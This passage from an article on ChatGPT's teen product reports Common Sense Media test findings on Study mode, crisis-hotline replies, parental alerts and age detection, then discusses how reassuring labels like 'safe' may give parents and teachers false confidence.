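When Study mode was off, a reminder suggesting it appeared in 91% of the tests. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 tests, up from about 80% before the launch. The new product therefore recommended study more often without preventing more shortcuts.

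The safety results were mixed. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. Testers also sent 201 messages that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards, while the share that recommended talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. More than a dozen new accounts linked to parents produced no alert within an hour of explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but Common Sense Media replied that some of its test accounts had been linked for longer.

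Testers also used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to see whether ChatGPT would detect a younger user. They sent about 1,000 messages over seven days and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never switched on the teen experience. A teenager who lies about their age at registration may therefore never receive its protections.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks as the launch, so the before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence. This does not affect the findings about the answer menu or the removable prefix, which describe how the product worked. The testers were adults following a plan, so the assessment shows what a teenager could do but not how many teenagers do it.

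### False assurance

Common Sense Media is concerned that the product could give parents "false confidence". A parent who has set Study Hours might stop asking how the homework got done, and a parent who sees ChatGPT mention their child's age might assume that teen protections are on. These are reasonable inferences, but the group tested a chatbot and did not study parents. Its earlier article, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argued that parental controls don't help most families because people do not understand or adopt them, which is a different problem from trusting the controls too much.

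Labels create a similar risk because they usually cover less than people might assume. A worksheet that wrongly gives 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5 can still be labelled "curriculum-aligned", since adding fractions is on the curriculum. An AI tutor can be labelled "safe" because it protects pupils' data and blocks violent content, even if it does their homework for them.

In the Turkish trial, pupils misjudged how much the tools had taught them. Those with GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm but still left pupils overconfident.

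Overconfidence about learning and failure to check for mistakes are separate problems. The closest evidence from schools on checking is a Turkish trial by Sungu and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues. Teachers who received a general AI teaching tool used it mainly to produce materials, which they accepted with little revision. Average test scores did not change significantly, but scores fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers. The trial did not vary the tool's description, so it cannot show that a reassuring label made teachers less careful. Doctors in the automation bias trial followed bad advice without any such label.

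These results make it plausible that words like "safe" or "curriculum-aligned" lead people to check less. Researchers could test this by giving teachers identical worksheets with planted errors, labeling half of them "curriculum-aligned", and counting the errors each group catches.

Changing people's routine may protect them better than changing a label. In a study by Islam and colleagues, also included in the Stanford review, some of the 42 American undergraduates had to answer questions themselves before consulting AI. They rated the AI as less credible than students with unrestricted access did. Lower trust may lead people to check answers more, but it could also lead them to reject good ones.
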